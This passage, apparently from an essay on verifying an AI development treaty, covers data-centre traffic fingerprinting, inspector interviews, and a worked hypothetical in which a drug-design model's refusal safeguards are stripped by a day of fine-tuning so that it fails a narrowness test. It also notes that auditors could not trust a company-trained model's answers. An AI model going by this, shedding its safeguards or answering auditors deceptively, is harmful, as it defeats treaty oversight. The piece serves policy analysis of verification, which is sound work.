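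A record of what goes into and out of a data centre might fill part of that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world, so that it could be checked later in a way both sides could trust. If inspectors could read a sample of that traffic, they could see whether customers of a drug-design service were asking it to write software. Companies and their customers would object strongly, and a hospital's objections might be hard to answer.

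Interviews could uncover plans that instruments can't detect. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, lets the treaty's agency question researchers, track their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors inside projects that are hard to tell from forbidden research. The number of people involved is manageable: Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and note that every commercial nuclear plant in the United States already has two resident inspectors. But Scher called verifying the research ban a weak point and a "question mark", and warned that it would become much harder once AI systems did most of the research. Auditors can interview engineers about a company's plans, but would have little reason to trust the answers of a model the company had trained.

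### A drug-design model applies for the exemption

Suppose that a company wants to build a model that designs drugs. It plans to start with a downloaded general model of DeepSeek-V3's size, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and train it further on a trillion tokens of chemistry papers, patents and laboratory results. That would take about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations

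which is twice what MIRI's agreement allows for further training of an old model. Under a treaty with the same limit and an exemption for narrow AI, the company would have to apply.

In the application, the company declares one task. A chemist describes in English a target protein and the properties a drug should have, and the model proposes molecules with a short explanation of each. The company submits its code, a list of its training data and the name of the original model. It promises to train the finished product to refuse all other requests.

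The committee's staff start with the documents. The method is on the approved list, the code is routine, and all the data the company will add concerns chemistry. But the original model has already learned from a large part of the internet, so the documents can't prove that the product will be narrow.

The staff then ask for a small pilot version and test it on 100 tasks outside drug design. It passes 18, mostly because it refuses the rest. It would count as narrow under a simple limit of 20, or if the inspectors had to prove it general. But the company has to prove it narrow, and 18 is too many. The inspectors next spend a day fine-tuning a copy to stop refusing, and the copy then passes 64. These scores are invented, but O'Brien and colleagues' experiments suggest that safeguards added after training are easy to undo. The pilot therefore fails the redesign condition whoever has the burden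 of proof.

The committee refuses the exemption and explains what it would accept. The company could train a model from scratch on molecules, protein sequences and laboratory measurements, with no prose. Chemists would fill in a form instead of typing a request, and the model would return only chemical structures. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² operations, so under MIRI's limits it would need approval and monitoring but no exemption.

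The company objects that much of what chemists know exists only in the text of papers. The objection is fair, and the new model may well be worse. The committee suggests using a permitted language model to turn the papers into tables of measurements before training begins. It forbids the company from connecting that language model to the finished product, because the two would then count as one system.

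The second design is easy to judge. The model can't attempt the 100 tasks, because the form doesn't accept them and the network has never learned a human language. Converting it would mean training a language model. The committee approves it for a year, provided that inspectors can rerun a sample of the training to confirm what data was used and that the company reports any later training above a small threshold. A separate panel still has to consider whether the model could design poisons.
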